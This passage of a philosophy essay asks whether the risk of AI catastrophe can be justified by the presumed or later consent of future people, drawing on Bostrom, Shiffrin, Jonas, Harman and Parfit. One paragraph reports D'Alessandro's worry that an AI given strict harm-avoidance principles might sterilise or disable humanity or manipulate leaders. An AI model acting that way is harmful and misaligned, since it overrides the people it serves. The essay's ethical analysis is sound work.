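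This is a good answer to the lightning case, but the lightning is unrelated to the decision that needs approval. When a child dies in surgery, the operation itself prevents the approval that was supposed to justify it. If the surgery carries a 20% risk of death, her parents can be at most 80% confident that she will live to approve of it. Likewise, if there is a 20% risk that AI kills everyone, developers can be at most 80% confident that people now alive will live to approve of its development. Developers who appeal instead to the approval of people born after a success are relying on people who would never exist if AI killed everyone.

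The weak point in Gerald Dworkin's wager is that parents can influence the result. They restrict their children and also teach them the values the children will later use to judge the restrictions. Members of a religious cult can do this so thoroughly that their children never think of objecting. Chwang agrees that approval produced by brainwashing is worthless, but says the same is true of consent given beforehand. He thinks approval counts if the person reached it through their own reasoning. A pedestrian who is pulled back from an unsafe bridge and then told about the danger can make up his own mind. Chwang has no doubt that ordinary upbringing is legitimate, but he leaves it to others to say exactly how it differs from indoctrination.

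If AI transforms the world, the people who grow up in it will be more like a child brought up in a faith than like the pedestrian. AI systems may teach them, choose much of what they read and help them think through moral questions. Their approval might still be sincere and reasonable, but it would be weak evidence that the gamble was justified. It would not even show that the gamble had succeeded, since a tyranny with the same tools could make its subjects approve of the gamble just as warmly. Before giving their approval any weight, we would need to know what they had been free to read and say.

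Gunderson rejects subsequent consent altogether, because consent lets people control what others may do to them, and it can only do that if it comes first. If a thief takes your car and you later decide that you don't mind, the theft doesn't become a loan. A right would not protect you much if others could ignore it while they waited to see whether you approved. On Chwang's view, the thief would at least need good grounds to expect your approval. But the thief would be the one judging whether his grounds were good, just as AI companies would be judging their own predictions that future generations will be grateful.

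### Signing for people who do not exist

Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, argues that it is possible to consent on behalf of people who don't exist yet. Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children, some of them because it exposes someone to the serious risks of life without her consent. Pruss answers that parents can consent for her, as they do for a child in hospital. Some antinatalists reply that the child in hospital exists and the unconceived child doesn't, so there is nobody to consent for. If they are right, nobody can consent for future people, however much is known about them.

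Pruss thinks this reply would also imply that nobody can violate the autonomy of a person who doesn't exist, and he gives a counterexample. Someone builds a robot that lies dormant for 25 years, then picks a 20-year-old at random and forcibly performs cosmetic surgery on her. The builder has violated the autonomy of someone who had not been born when he built the robot. Pruss then describes a couple who have several children and expect more. They sign a single form allowing doctors to amputate a leg in case of otherwise untreatable gangrene, for all their present and future children. It seems absurd to say the form is valid for the children they already have but not for the next one.

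Antinatalists might reply that parents can decide for a child but not for the adult she will become. Pruss points out that amputating a child's limb affects the adult too. He adds that this view would permit a couple to have a child once they learned that any child of theirs would die painlessly at the age of four.

The robot shows that an act can wrong someone who is not yet born, but it doesn't follow that anyone can consent for her, because consenting for someone takes authority and wronging her does not. The form is better evidence, because the couple do seem to have that authority. But by the time the surgeon reads the form, the child exists, the couple are her parents, and they have not changed their minds. If another family had adopted her at birth, the surgeon would surely ask the adoptive parents and ignore the form. This suggests that the couple's signature takes effect through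 the authority they have once the child exists. If so, people who will be dead long before the patient is born cannot consent for her in this way.

The form also covers a rescue. It lets a surgeon amputate to save a child from gangrene when nothing else will work, but it doesn't let the parents expose her to gangrene in return for some benefit. Pruss considers part of this objection, that the child would otherwise die in pain, and replies that the surgeon could still amputate if she were unconscious and would die painlessly. But even then, the operation saves her life. Pruss would need a further argument to extend the amputation case to the risks of being born, and developers would need another to extend it from there to the risks of AI.

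Gunderson takes the opposite view. Writing about heritable genetic changes, he thinks it is confused to speak of future people as consenting to, or refusing, anything done now. He also thinks we can't work out what they would say, because we don't know what their culture, technology or moral debates will be like. The philosopher Fritz Allhoff suggested that we can at least presume consent to goods that are useful whatever else one wants, such as intelligence. Gunderson replies that for any such good we can imagine someone who would reject it. A person with painful memories, for instance, may not want a better memory.

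Gunderson's view doesn't help opponents of AI either, if their only complaint is that nobody has asked future people. If a right to be asked makes sense only for people who can answer, future people don't have one. Parents who prevent a child from inheriting a fatal disease such as Tay-Sachs have not asked her, and hardly anyone thinks they should hold back for that reason. He proposes that we protect later generations' capacity to reason about right and wrong and to act on their conclusions, whatever they turn out to value. That would count heavily against a lasting tyranny, and against any future in which people merely did as AI systems told them. It would give less guidance on how much risk of those outcomes is tolerable.

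### Who could stand in for the parents

Even if proxy consent for the unborn is possible, it matters who gives it. Parents' consent carries weight partly because the law and other people recognise their role, they are supposed to decide for the child's sake, and they have no large competing interest of their own. It also carries weight because the child has no safer option and the risk is limited, either absolutely, as in research, or in proportion to the danger she already faces. In hard medical cases, the trouble is usually that one of these features is missing.

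The table compares the parents of the child with the heart condition with three candidates who might claim to decide for future people.

| Condition | Parents of the child in surgery | AI developers | Governments | People now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised role | Yes | None | Over their own citizens; doubtful over later generations | None, except through governments |
| Decides for the person's sake | Yes | Partly, alongside profit and competition | Partly, alongside the wishes of current voters | Mostly not, if they reason as Bostrom suggests |
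| No rival stake | Usually | No | No | No |
| No safer option | Yes: she will die in 3 years | Delay, if rivals also wait | Delay, alone or by agreement | Delay, but many of them would die first |
| Limited risk | 20%, against near-certain early death | No agreed limit | No agreed limit | No agreed limit |

Governments come closest to meeting the first condition. They pass laws that outlast the voters who supported them, and they already make decisions for children whose parents fail them. But Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out that future people cannot take part in politics or markets, so they cannot reward or punish a government for how it treats them. The paper mentions institutions designed to represent future generations. These would resemble the guardian a court appoints when parents have a conflict of interest. Such a guardian would have a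 recognised role, no product to sell, and the power to refuse.

The conflict of interest between the living and future people is clearest in the timing of a launch. In Bostrom's simplest model, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the living do best with a launch after about nine years, when the risk is about 19%. After 30 years the risk would be about 2%. At the present rate, nearly 1.9 billion people would die during those 30 years, a terrible loss for the living, but the delay would not shorten the life of anyone born in 2200. Someone deciding purely for the people of 2200 would therefore wait much longer, unless other dangers grew worse in the meantime or safety research stalled without more advanced systems to study. The living may still be right to want an earlier launch, but they would want it for their own sake.

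Waiting changes who is born, so it would not give any particular person of 2200 better odds. This weakens the comparison with a child whose parents choose a safer operation. But it doesn't help those who claim to be proxies, because if no particular person's odds could improve, there is also no particular person on whose behalf they could accept the gamble.

The last condition is that the risk must be acceptable given what would happen otherwise. A 20% risk of death is reasonable for a child with three years to live but unacceptable for a healthy one. Future people are not ill, but they may be born into a world with diseases and other dangers that AI could have removed. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin distinguishes sharply between imposing risks on people to save them from harm and imposing risks to give them an extra benefit. The case for presuming future people's consent to AI risk depends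 heavily on which of these applies.

### Consent from everyone alive

Developers cannot ask future people to consent to AI risk. Governments could ask present people, but it is hard to say what they should ask for. Häggström begins from the medical idea of *informed consent*, which requires that a patient understand a treatment and agree to it before doctors begin. He cites a dilemma from Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes about risk. If each person affected by a large project has a veto, a single objector can stop it, and technological progress would come to a halt. If they don't have a veto, Hansson says, it is wrong to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, a person who refuses the risk of a worldwide catastrophe still faces it if others accept it.

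Häggström thinks the closest comparison to AI development is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which would also affect virtually everyone. He concludes that informed consent is the wrong standard for such projects, but he does not conclude that companies may go ahead without asking. He wants democratic elections in which the risks of AI are central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about them, and as of August 2025 he saw no such elections. He also thinks consent would be needed even if catastrophe were impossible, because success would throw the labour market into chaos and transform every part of society.

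A vote would be a different kind of consent from a patient's, but it would still have some value. Governments decide by majority to build roads on which some people will certainly die, and few of us think that each victim had to consent. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* (1998) notes that theorists have tried to justify acts and policies by the consent of a majority of someone's fellow citizens, and even by the consent of her ancestors. A vote held today would have to rely on the consent of ancestors to cover the people of 2200. That is the less convincing of the two justifications, since hardly anybody now would accept a serious danger on the ground that a majority had voted for it in 1850.

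Some risks may also be unacceptable even if people agree to them. Segal and Wendler imagine a study that has a 50% chance of killing each of its ten volunteers and a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. They think the study would be wrong even if all ten fully understood and agreed. Similarly, giving someone permission to play Russian roulette with your head doesn't make it permissible. One explanation they offer is that people make mistakes, and are better off without the power to make mistakes this large. They say their view also rules out a study with a 99% chance of saving billions of lives, though they allow that real emergencies might be different.

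If that is right, a majority could not approve a large net risk either. But this limit, too, concerns risks that people run for the benefit of others. It wouldn't stop a dying person from accepting a dangerous treatment, or a voter from accepting AI because she expects it to cure her. It applies more clearly to young and healthy people who would be outvoted by the old and sick, and to anyone who expects no share in the gains.

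Polls so far give little support to the claim that people would accept the gamble if asked. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Nearly two-thirds said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About one in twenty favoured the present course of fast development with little regulation. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the issue, found that year that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while about one in ten were more excited than concerned.

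These surveys covered one country, and neither measured how much risk of death people would accept for a much longer life, which is what Häggström and Bostrom disagree about. Someone who asks for proof of safety might still take a 1% risk if a doctor told her she would otherwise die within the year. The surveys also asked people for their own opinions, whereas a person voting as a proxy would have to decide what risk to accept for people born long after her death, who would gain nothing from her rushing.

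## Risks taken to prevent harm and risks taken to confer a benefit

A guardian deciding for the people of 2200 would want to know whether AI would save them from something bad or only improve lives that were already good. Many people think this difference matters even when the gain is the same size. A surgeon may operate on a dying child without her consent, but he may not operate on a healthy one to make her a faster runner, even if she would later be glad of her speed.

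Shiffrin defends this distinction in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). In a wrongful life suit, a child born with a serious condition seeks damages from someone whose negligence led to her birth, usually a doctor who failed to warn her parents. Courts have rejected most of these suits, partly because judges doubt that anyone can be worse off for having been born.

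### The broken arm and the gold

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, thought that a child with a life worth living has no complaint of this kind. He compared her to a man whose arm a rescuer has to break to save him from something worse, such as death. The man can't complain about the arm, because the rescue as a whole leaves him better off. In the same way, the child's parents have benefited her on balance, and the hardships came with the benefit.

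Shiffrin agrees that the rescuer acts rightly, but she thinks he does harm the man and is justified by the greater harm he prevents. To show that an overall gain would not be enough, she imagines someone breaking an unconscious patient's arm to give her a supernormal memory or twenty extra IQ points. The patient may gain a great deal, but breaking her arm still seems wrong. Shiffrin adds that, at the very least, it is much harder to justify than breaking it to prevent death or a serious disability. She calls benefits like the better memory *pure benefits*, meaning goods that don't consist in removing or preventing a harm.

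People often picture harm and benefit as opposite directions on a single scale, like negative and positive numbers. On this picture, moving someone from −10 to −5 is worth as much as moving her from 5 to 10. Shiffrin thinks this misses what is special about harm, since we have stronger reasons to prevent harm than to confer benefits, and stronger reasons not to cause it. Giving the lower half of the scale extra weight would reflect this difference without explaining it.

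Her own account of harm is non-comparative. She defines a harm as a condition, such as pain, injury, disability or death, that sets a person at odds with her own will, so that she endures her life instead of directing it. On this account, the man with the broken arm is harmed even though he would be dead without the injury, and someone with an ordinary memory is not harmed even though she would be better off with a supernormal one.

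Shiffrin then imagines a man called Wealthy who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He cannot visit or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth millions of dollars. He tries not to hit anyone but knows he might. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who would still have had the gold if it had landed at his feet.

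Wealthy gave the islanders an excellent deal, judged by the odds. Most people would probably accept a one in a hundred chance of a broken arm for several million dollars, and Unlucky may admit that he himself came out ahead. Shiffrin holds that Wealthy has still wronged him and is accountable for the injury. This matters for the argument about AI because Wealthy cannot ask the islanders, the gamble is in their interest, and he has good grounds for thinking they would take it. If he wrongs Unlucky anyway, ex ante benefit and hypothetical consent do not justify imposing a risk, even together.

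Wealthy's conduct may look bad partly because he was careless, since he could have dropped the gold on an empty beach. If he had no safer way to deliver it, his conduct looks better, though he would surely still owe Unlucky the hospital bill. But AI also compares badly with the gold because someone born into a ruined world would have nothing to offset the harm, whereas Unlucky has his millions.

Shiffrin gives four reasons to distrust appeals to the hypothetical consent of people who do not exist yet. First, nobody will suffer great harm if we do nothing. Second, if we act, the harm may be very severe. Third, those who suffer it cannot escape their situation without great hardship. Fourth, our guess about what they would accept isn't based on anything we know about them as individuals. An AI catastrophe could be severe and inescapable, and we know nothing about the individuals of 2200. So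 someone who defends the gamble for their sake has to reject the first reason and argue that doing nothing would cause great harm.

### Staking everything others have

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar rule twenty years earlier by thinking about technology. In a section on the element of wager in human action, he notes that almost anything we do puts other people's interests at some risk. Banning all such wagers would rule out acting at all, so he asks whether anyone may stake everything that others have.

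Hans Jonas thinks it is sometimes permissible to stake the whole of other people's interests for their own sake. In a passage that Gabriel (2018) reproduces for ethics students in Vienna in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, he writes that preventing the greatest evil can justify this, but bringing about the greatest good cannot. His example is a statesman who risks his nation's existence in a war because the alternative is worse. He thinks the great ventures of technology fall outside this exception because people undertake them to keep improving on what they already have, with an earthly paradise as the most ambitious goal, and not to save what exists or end something intolerable.

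Jonas is stricter about risks to humanity as a whole. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his demand that nobody ever gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole". He also denies that we can presume future humanity's consent to its own non-existence or dehumanisation, which rules out the argument from hypothetical consent.

Jonas's strict rule is hard to apply if humanity is in danger anyway. Suppose that an engineered pandemic is likely to destroy civilisation and that only advanced AI could prevent it. Then people are gambling with humanity's existence whether they build the AI or not. For uncertain cases, Jonas advises listening to prophecies of doom more than to prophecies of salvation. A government that followed this advice would take the danger of AI more seriously than the hope of a cure for cancer, but the advice would not help it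 choose between the risk from AI and the risk from the pandemic.

Jonas wrote that an ethics of preservation might demand greater sacrifices than any earlier effort to improve the human lot. In the case of AI, people who are already ill would make many of the sacrifices that caution requires.

### Is old age something to be rescued from?

Nearly all the gain in Bostrom's calculations comes from people no longer growing old and dying, so it matters a great deal whether ageing is a harm.

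Shiffrin's own account gives a good reason to count the effects of old age as harms. She counts death, pain and disability as harms, and old age brings all of them. A woman with advanced dementia has lost the power to direct her life about as completely as anyone can, and her loss is no less a harm because many other people suffer it. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up. Offering their parents a vaccine would have been offering a rescue, however normal the deaths seemed at the time.

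The better argument for seeing a life of centuries as a pure benefit is that the child with the heart condition needs rescuing because she is about to lose most of a normal life, whereas someone who dies at 90 has already had one. The 90-year-old could have lived longer, but the islanders could also have been richer, and nobody thinks their ordinary prosperity was an emergency. Someone might argue instead that AI would only postpone death, since even Bostrom's long-lived people eventually die. But that would imply that the surgeon doesn't rescue the child, since she will eventually die too.

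It seems most plausible that AI might bring both rescue from harm and pure benefit. Curing dementia and heart disease would prevent harm on any account, while a sixth century of good health looks more like the gold. If so, Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% cannot be the risk worth taking in a rescue, because it depends on the extra centuries. The 33% that his formula gives when success adds only 20 years is a closer estimate.

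Even that figure does not show that every living person is being rescued. A rescuer endangers the same person he is trying to save. If a healthy woman of 25 has to share a risk so that a man of 80 can live, she is mostly being used to rescue him, although she may also benefit when she is old. The rescue argument also fits sick children better than it fits most living adults, who can consent or refuse for themselves, unlike the patients in Feinberg's and Shiffrin's cases.

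A laboratory that develops a vaccine against a disease expected to strike children in 2050 is preventing harm, even though none of those children exists yet. So the fact that people not yet conceived aren't ill doesn't settle whether a risk taken for them prevents harm. The timing of the harm matters more. Someone born in 2100 might begin to suffer seriously from ageing around 2160, after 40 years of adult life in which others could ask her opinion. Doctors wouldn't perform an operation with a 20% risk of death on a healthy newborn to prevent an illness she would get at 60. They would wait and let her decide. Feinberg's rescuer can't wait, because the man may die before he can answer.

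A defender of AI might answer that the people of 2100 could not decide for themselves alone either. Any risk they accepted would also fall on their children, and if every generation left the decision to the next, nobody would ever get the cure. This is a serious point, but it supports the claim that sick people may endanger the unborn for their own benefit, not that the unborn need rescuing. It is also strongest if the odds never improve, and safety research may well improve them.

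### Rescue from other catastrophes

Hardly anyone considers a global pandemic or a nuclear war a normal part of life, so protecting people from them looks more clearly like rescue. Aaronson gave this kind of reason for tolerating a 2% risk from AI. If some other disaster will probably wreck the world unless AI helps prevent it, developing AI resembles breaking the trapped man's arm, and Jonas's exception for averting the greatest evil seems to apply.

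The rescuer, though, knows that the man is in grave danger and that no gentler method will save him. For the comparison to hold, AI developers would need to show that the dangers AI is meant to prevent are large and that safer measures would not do nearly as well. Estimates of those dangers differ widely, and better vaccines, arms control and narrow AI tools that pose little danger of their own might remove much of the threat. If so, the comparison would not justify building superintelligence, because a rescuer who could throw a rope has no justification for breaking the man's arm.

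Preventing harm is an odd justification for taking a risk when the harm would come from other people's AI. A company may claim, perhaps correctly, that it has to build a risky system because a careless rival will otherwise build a worse one. But its rivals can say the same about it, so each company claims to protect the public from a danger that they create together. A government that could restrain all of them would not need to accept one company's risk to prevent another's.

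For people not yet conceived, it also matters which kind of catastrophe AI would prevent. On Shiffrin's account, extinction harms the people it kills but not those who are never conceived, because they endure nothing. Preventing extinction therefore doesn't save them from harm. A tyranny lasting centuries, by contrast, would harm future people, because they would be born into it and suffer. Anyone who credits AI with saving future people from extinction by other causes must also count the risk that AI itself causes extinction as a danger to them.

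### The objection from having children

The main objection to Shiffrin's distinction is that it seems to forbid having children. Every child will suffer pain and loss and will die, and nobody can ask her beforehand whether she accepts this. Her parents do not save her from anything by conceiving her, because nobody is in danger before conception, so if life benefits her at all, it is a pure benefit. Parents are therefore in Wealthy's position, except that every child is harmed, while only some of Wealthy's cubes hit anyone. Most people are certain that ordinary parents do nothing wrong, so they may reasonably conclude that the distinction is mistaken.

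Shiffrin accepts much of the comparison, since parents also impose on their child the burdens of moral responsibility, the fear of death and the risk that her life will go terribly wrong. But she describes her attitude to procreation as equivocal and does not conclude that it is wrong all things considered. She says that imposing burdens without consent may be morally problematic but not always impermissible, or that having children may be a special case. She insists only that those who impose the burdens may have to answer for the resulting harm, which is why she is more sympathetic than most courts to wrongful life suits.

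This is reasonable to think about parents, who are usually present to answer for what they have done and who spend many years looking after the child. It is much less comforting when applied to AI. Wealthy can pay for Unlucky's treatment, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. After a lasting loss of human control, the developers would be dead or powerless, and no sum could restore what people had lost. If being answerable is what makes imposing a risk tolerable, a risk of existential catastrophe is among the hardest to excuse.

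Pruss escapes the objection by letting parents consent for their future child, an authority that AI developers lack. Rivka Weinberg, in *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2016), instead treats procreation as a risk that parents impose on a child, largely because they want to have one. She considers this fair only if the parents intend to raise, love and nurture the child, and if it would not have been irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children under the same conditions. Everybody is someone's child and many people want to be parents, so each of us can weigh the danger of being born into a hard life against our own interest in having a family. A small chance of a hard life passes this test, but a large chance of a short and agonising life does not.

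Weinberg's account would appeal to a defender of AI because it permits people to impose a risk partly for their own sake. Her requirement of love has no obvious counterpart in AI development, since nobody develops AI in order to raise the people of 2200. It is easier to extend to AI the exchange in which people accept a risk as a condition of being born and may then impose the same risk on others. Would you have accepted a 10% risk that your great-grandparents' generation would leave you a ruined world, if your own generation could then take the same risk? Every generation would get the same permission, and after ten generations the chance that none of them had ruined the world would be about 35%. If each took a risk of 0.1%, it would be about 99%.

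Weinberg's test also assumes that the person applying it will exist, so it covers the danger of being born into a bad world but leaves out the risk of extinction. Kumar's description of future people as "whoever lives in the further future" also leaves out that risk.

### Where strict harm-avoidance leads

The objection from having children applies to more than Shiffrin's paper. The philosopher David Benatar has argued that having children is wrong because most human lives are very bad. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) points out that people don't need this premise if they accept a moral theory on which the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. If a harmful act is permissible only when its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms, then having children is wrong as long as the good in a typical life does not vastly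 outweigh the bad. He adds that the same conclusion follows from a ban on imposing serious harm without consent, and he names Shiffrin among those who defend that argument, although she does not herself conclude that having children is wrong.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extend this reasoning to everyday acts. Driving to the shops can change the timing of conceptions, so it can help cause the lives of people who would not otherwise have existed, including all their suffering. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, everyone should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro favours a reply by Charlotte Unruh. She holds that, other things being equal, causing harm is no worse than allowing it when an act does not raise anyone's risk as judged beforehand. The drive raises nobody's risk merely by changing who is born. AI development raises the risk for people alive now, so Unruh's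 reply would not excuse it.

D'Alessandro mainly worries about what would happen if developers gave a powerful AI system principles of this sort. If the system expected people to use it to create enormous numbers of new beings, it might try to stop them from doing so. It could disable or sterilise humanity, or persuade a small group of leaders that nobody should have children. People who notice that their moral theory leads to extinction usually begin to doubt the theory, and he warns that we cannot rely on an AI system to do the same.

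A strict rule against harming people to give them a pure benefit is an awkward ground for opposing AI development. It forbids gambling with the lives of future people, but it also forbids creating them, and nobody would ever break it in a world without people. An opponent could use it to object to killing those now alive or to leaving survivors in misery, but not if everybody simply stopped having children. She would need some other reason for thinking that the end of humanity would be bad.

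### If the difference is one of degree

Shiffrin's more cautious claim, that it is much harder to justify harming people for a pure benefit, avoids these conclusions. D'Alessandro discusses a rule under which a harm counts twice as much as a benefit of the same size. Parents could then have children as long as the expected benefits were at least double the expected harms. But he sees a difficulty in that the closer the two weights are to being equal, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, which judges acts only by how good their results are.

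Our confidence that ordinary parents do nothing wrong also limits how much extra weight harm can have. Suppose the good things in a typical life outweigh the bad by five to one, and only the benefit to the child can justify having her. Then harms cannot count more than five times as much as benefits, or having children would usually be wrong. Nobody knows the true ratio, but few people would put it at a hundred to one. Someone who agrees with Weinberg could give harm somewhat more weight, because Weinberg also counts the parents' interest in having a family.

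The table applies several weights for losses to the case of a child born next year who can expect to live 73 years. If success would add *G* years to her life, and losing a year counts *w* times as much as gaining one, her break-even risk is *G* / (*G* + 73*w*).

| How much a lost year counts, compared with a gained one | Success adds 20 years | Success adds 1,327 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 22% | 95% |
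| Twice as much | 12% | 90% |
| Five times as much | 5% | 78% |
| Ten times as much | 3% | 65% |

If death from ageing is a harm and AI would prevent it, the extra weight applies to both sides and cancels out, so the first row applies. If the extra years are a pure benefit, one of the lower rows applies. The distinction matters a lot when success would add only 20 years. A 10% risk would then be in the child's interest if AI prevents a harm, but unjustified if the added years are a pure benefit and lost years count five times as much as gained ones. The distinction hardly matters when success would add 1,327 years, because a gain that large outweighs the risk under any weighting that doesn't also condemn ordinary parents.

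A fixed weight seems to be the wrong way to express Shiffrin's thought. If each cube of gold were worth ten times as much, Wealthy would have hardly any more right to drop it on people. How badly he might hurt someone, and how likely he is to do it, seem to matter more than how rich he would make the rest. The guidelines on research with children already set a limit of this kind, whatever the study might discover. A similar limit could apply to severe harms imposed for pure benefits, with more risk allowed for rescue.

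Prospective parents often seem to reason like this. If both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, each pregnancy has a one in four chance of producing a child who will suffer greatly and usually die within a few years. Many such couples have embryos tested or decide against pregnancy, and it would not occur to most of them that three very happy lives could make up for the fourth. Yet couples in general accept a risk of about 3% that their baby will have a serious birth defect, though doctors can treat many of these defects. So a limit on the chance of a terrible life could be far below 25% and still allow ordinary couples to have children.

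If a similar limit applied to AI, developers could not justify exceeding it by promising longer lives to everyone else. For the unborn, though, the limit would cover only the chance of a lasting bad outcome that people survive, which most published estimates of AI risk do not separate from the chance of extinction. A couple who carry the Tay-Sachs gene can also respect the limit without knowing which child they will have, because they are thinking of whichever child is born. If they ignored it and had a child whose life was hard but still worth living, she would owe her existence to their decision, so it is not obvious that she could complain.

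## Whether anyone in the future could complain

Suppose a woman born in 2200 thinks that people in our time took far too much risk with AI. To complain on her own behalf, she has to say how the risk made her worse off. But if we had been more careful, her grandparents would probably never have met, and she would never have existed. Some writers conclude that we cannot wrong anyone in the distant future by taking the risk, however badly it turns out.

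This claim is weaker than ex ante benefit, because it implies only that no future person has a grievance, not that the gamble is good for future people. Many defenders of AI development would be content with the weaker claim.

### The argument that nobody is wronged

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. The risky one makes people somewhat richer for a century but requires burying nuclear waste that will stay radioactive for thousands of years. The community chooses it, and many centuries later an earthquake releases the radiation. Thousands of people develop an incurable disease that has no symptoms until it kills them at about 40. Their lives are still worth living, and none of them would have been born if the community had chosen the safe policy. Kumar believes the policy wrongs them anyway, but it's hard to see what they could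 claim to have lost.

The same reasoning covers each way the AI gamble could end. If it succeeds, later people have very good lives and owe them to the gamble. If it causes a catastrophe that leaves survivors, later generations are in the position of the earthquake victims. Their lives are worse than those other people would have had, but they would otherwise never have existed. If it causes extinction, there are no later generations. The people killed would have a grievance, but most or all of them would already have existed when the developers took the risk.

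The argument has two limits. Someone whose life is so miserable that it isn't worth living can still complain, because it would have been better for her never to have existed. The argument also doesn't apply to people whose identities are already settled, such as a child conceived next month.

In *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, the law professor Crespi accepts the conclusion for people far enough in the future. He considers putting all high-level radioactive waste in steel barrels that would last perhaps 200 years and dropping them in the Pacific. He argues that if an act matters morally only through its effects on the rights or interests of particular people, we owe distant generations nothing. They would endorse whatever policy we chose, because they could not have existed without it.

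Crespi wants governments to judge each policy by its effects on people now alive. He also wants them to give full weight to those people's wish to protect later generations, even when he thinks the wish rests on a mistake, so he doesn't infer that we should dump the waste. But he expects that wish to weaken as more people understand the argument.

If Crespi is right, the decision about AI belongs entirely to the living, which is how Bostrom's calculation treats it. But this doesn't favour taking the gamble. The argument implies that a reckless launch, a careful launch and a permanent ban on advanced AI would all wrong no one born in 2200, because those people would owe their existence to whichever choice was made.

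Woollard explains in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* that Parfit's own answer was to replace the premise that a wrong needs a victim with an impersonal principle of beneficence.

One can also accept the premise and ask whether a life worth living is enough to rule out a complaint. In *Protecting the Unconceived*, a 1989 article about fertility treatment, Peters argues that a hard life may be worth living, in that it is better than dying, and still not be good enough to justify starting it. Death takes something from an actual person, but a child who is never conceived loses nothing. He thinks this may help explain why some people with birth defects say that others should prevent lives like theirs, although they find their own worth living.

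This matters for people born into a lasting tyranny. They might want to go on living, as people in terrible conditions usually do, and still have grounds for objecting to what brought them there. But if Peters is right, this only raises the quality of life below which people have a complaint, and those whose lives were poor but clearly worth having would still have none.

### Asking the survivors

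A defender might make the stronger claim that people living after a success will approve of the gamble. This appeal to subsequent consent has a special weakness when the gamble might kill everyone.

If history ran 1,000 times from today, and each time the developers took a gamble with a 10% risk of extinction, the gamble would succeed in about 900 runs. Even if everyone alive in 2200 in those runs were delighted with the result, there would be nobody to ask in the other 100. The table shows the results at higher risks. The last column gives the expected further years of life for someone alive at the launch, using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years after a success.

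| Risk of extinction | Populations that approve | Runs with nobody to ask | Approval among those who can answer | Expected years for someone alive at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 100% | 1,260 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 100% | 700 |
| 99% | 10 | 990 | 100% | 14 |

Without a launch, the person in the last column could expect 40 years, so a 99% risk is terrible for her. Yet the 10 surviving populations approve as unanimously as the 900 did. Their approval doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, because it leaves out the populations that didn't survive.

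If some runs ended in a ruined world, its people might say they disapproved, so the survey could detect that danger. It could not detect the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to answer. Counting the missing people as objecting would not help, because that would mean abandoning the idea that only people who exist can have an opinion that matters.

The approval might still seem to matter. People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel about them afterwards, and Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this is sensible. In her example, she is choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to the cinema, and she realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works. She thinks this is a good reason to work. She will be glad because working is the better choice, so her later gladness is a reliable sign of what she should do now.

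But a 14-year-old girl could argue in the same way for having a baby now. She can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad that he exists. Harman thinks that the girl should wait, and also that her later gladness would be entirely reasonable, even if she recognised that her life would have gone much better if she had waited.

Harman explains that the mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her son, and the girl doesn't love him yet. So Harman rejects the principle that if you will reasonably prefer something later, without being worse informed or a worse judge, you should prefer it now. If the girl waits, she will also be glad that she waited, because she will love the child she has in her twenties.

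People in 2200 will also love their families and friends, and they may reasonably be glad of whatever led to their existence. If we take the gamble on AI and it succeeds, they will be glad we took it. If we delay, different people will exist, and they will be glad we delayed. We are not yet attached to either group, so we cannot justify our choice by the preferences of one and ignore those of the other.

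A defender could reply that the people living after a success will be much gladder, since their lives will be so much better. A case from Harman makes this doubtful. Mary has four children and is only just coping, and a fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she made the worse choice and had one anyway, she would soon find the thought of life without the child unbearable. If she made the better choice, she would feel only a mild satisfaction at having been sensible.

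Even when a choice doesn't affect who will exist, a person's later gladness about it can be a poor guide to whether it was right. Harman considers parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, which would let him hear. If they refuse, he may grow up with friends, interests and a character shaped by deafness, and be glad that nobody cured him. Harman thinks his gladness would be reasonable, but that his parents should still choose the implant, a view that many deaf people reject. Similarly, a person alive today might live through centuries of AI-driven change and be unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. Her approval of the risk would then be better evidence of how she had changed than of whether it had been worth taking.

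Some approval after a success would be better evidence than this. If people in 2200 were glad because nobody they knew had dementia, their gladness would be a sign of something good, as Harman's was when she chose her paper over the cinema. But opponents of the gamble already agree that a world without dementia would be good. They object to the chance of not getting there.

### Whether existing can be a benefit

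A defender who relies on ex ante benefit has to show that the gamble was good for future people, not just that the survivors are content. For someone who would be born only if the gamble succeeded, the alternative was never existing. The defender therefore has to say whether existing can be better for a person than never existing, and either answer creates a problem for her argument.

The philosopher John Broome argues that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, then never existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Roberts (2003) points out in *Can it ever be better never to have existed at all?* that the same reasoning suggests existing cannot be worse for a person either, even if her life is nothing but agony. One can still say that such a life is bad for her, but not that it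 is worse for her than never existing.

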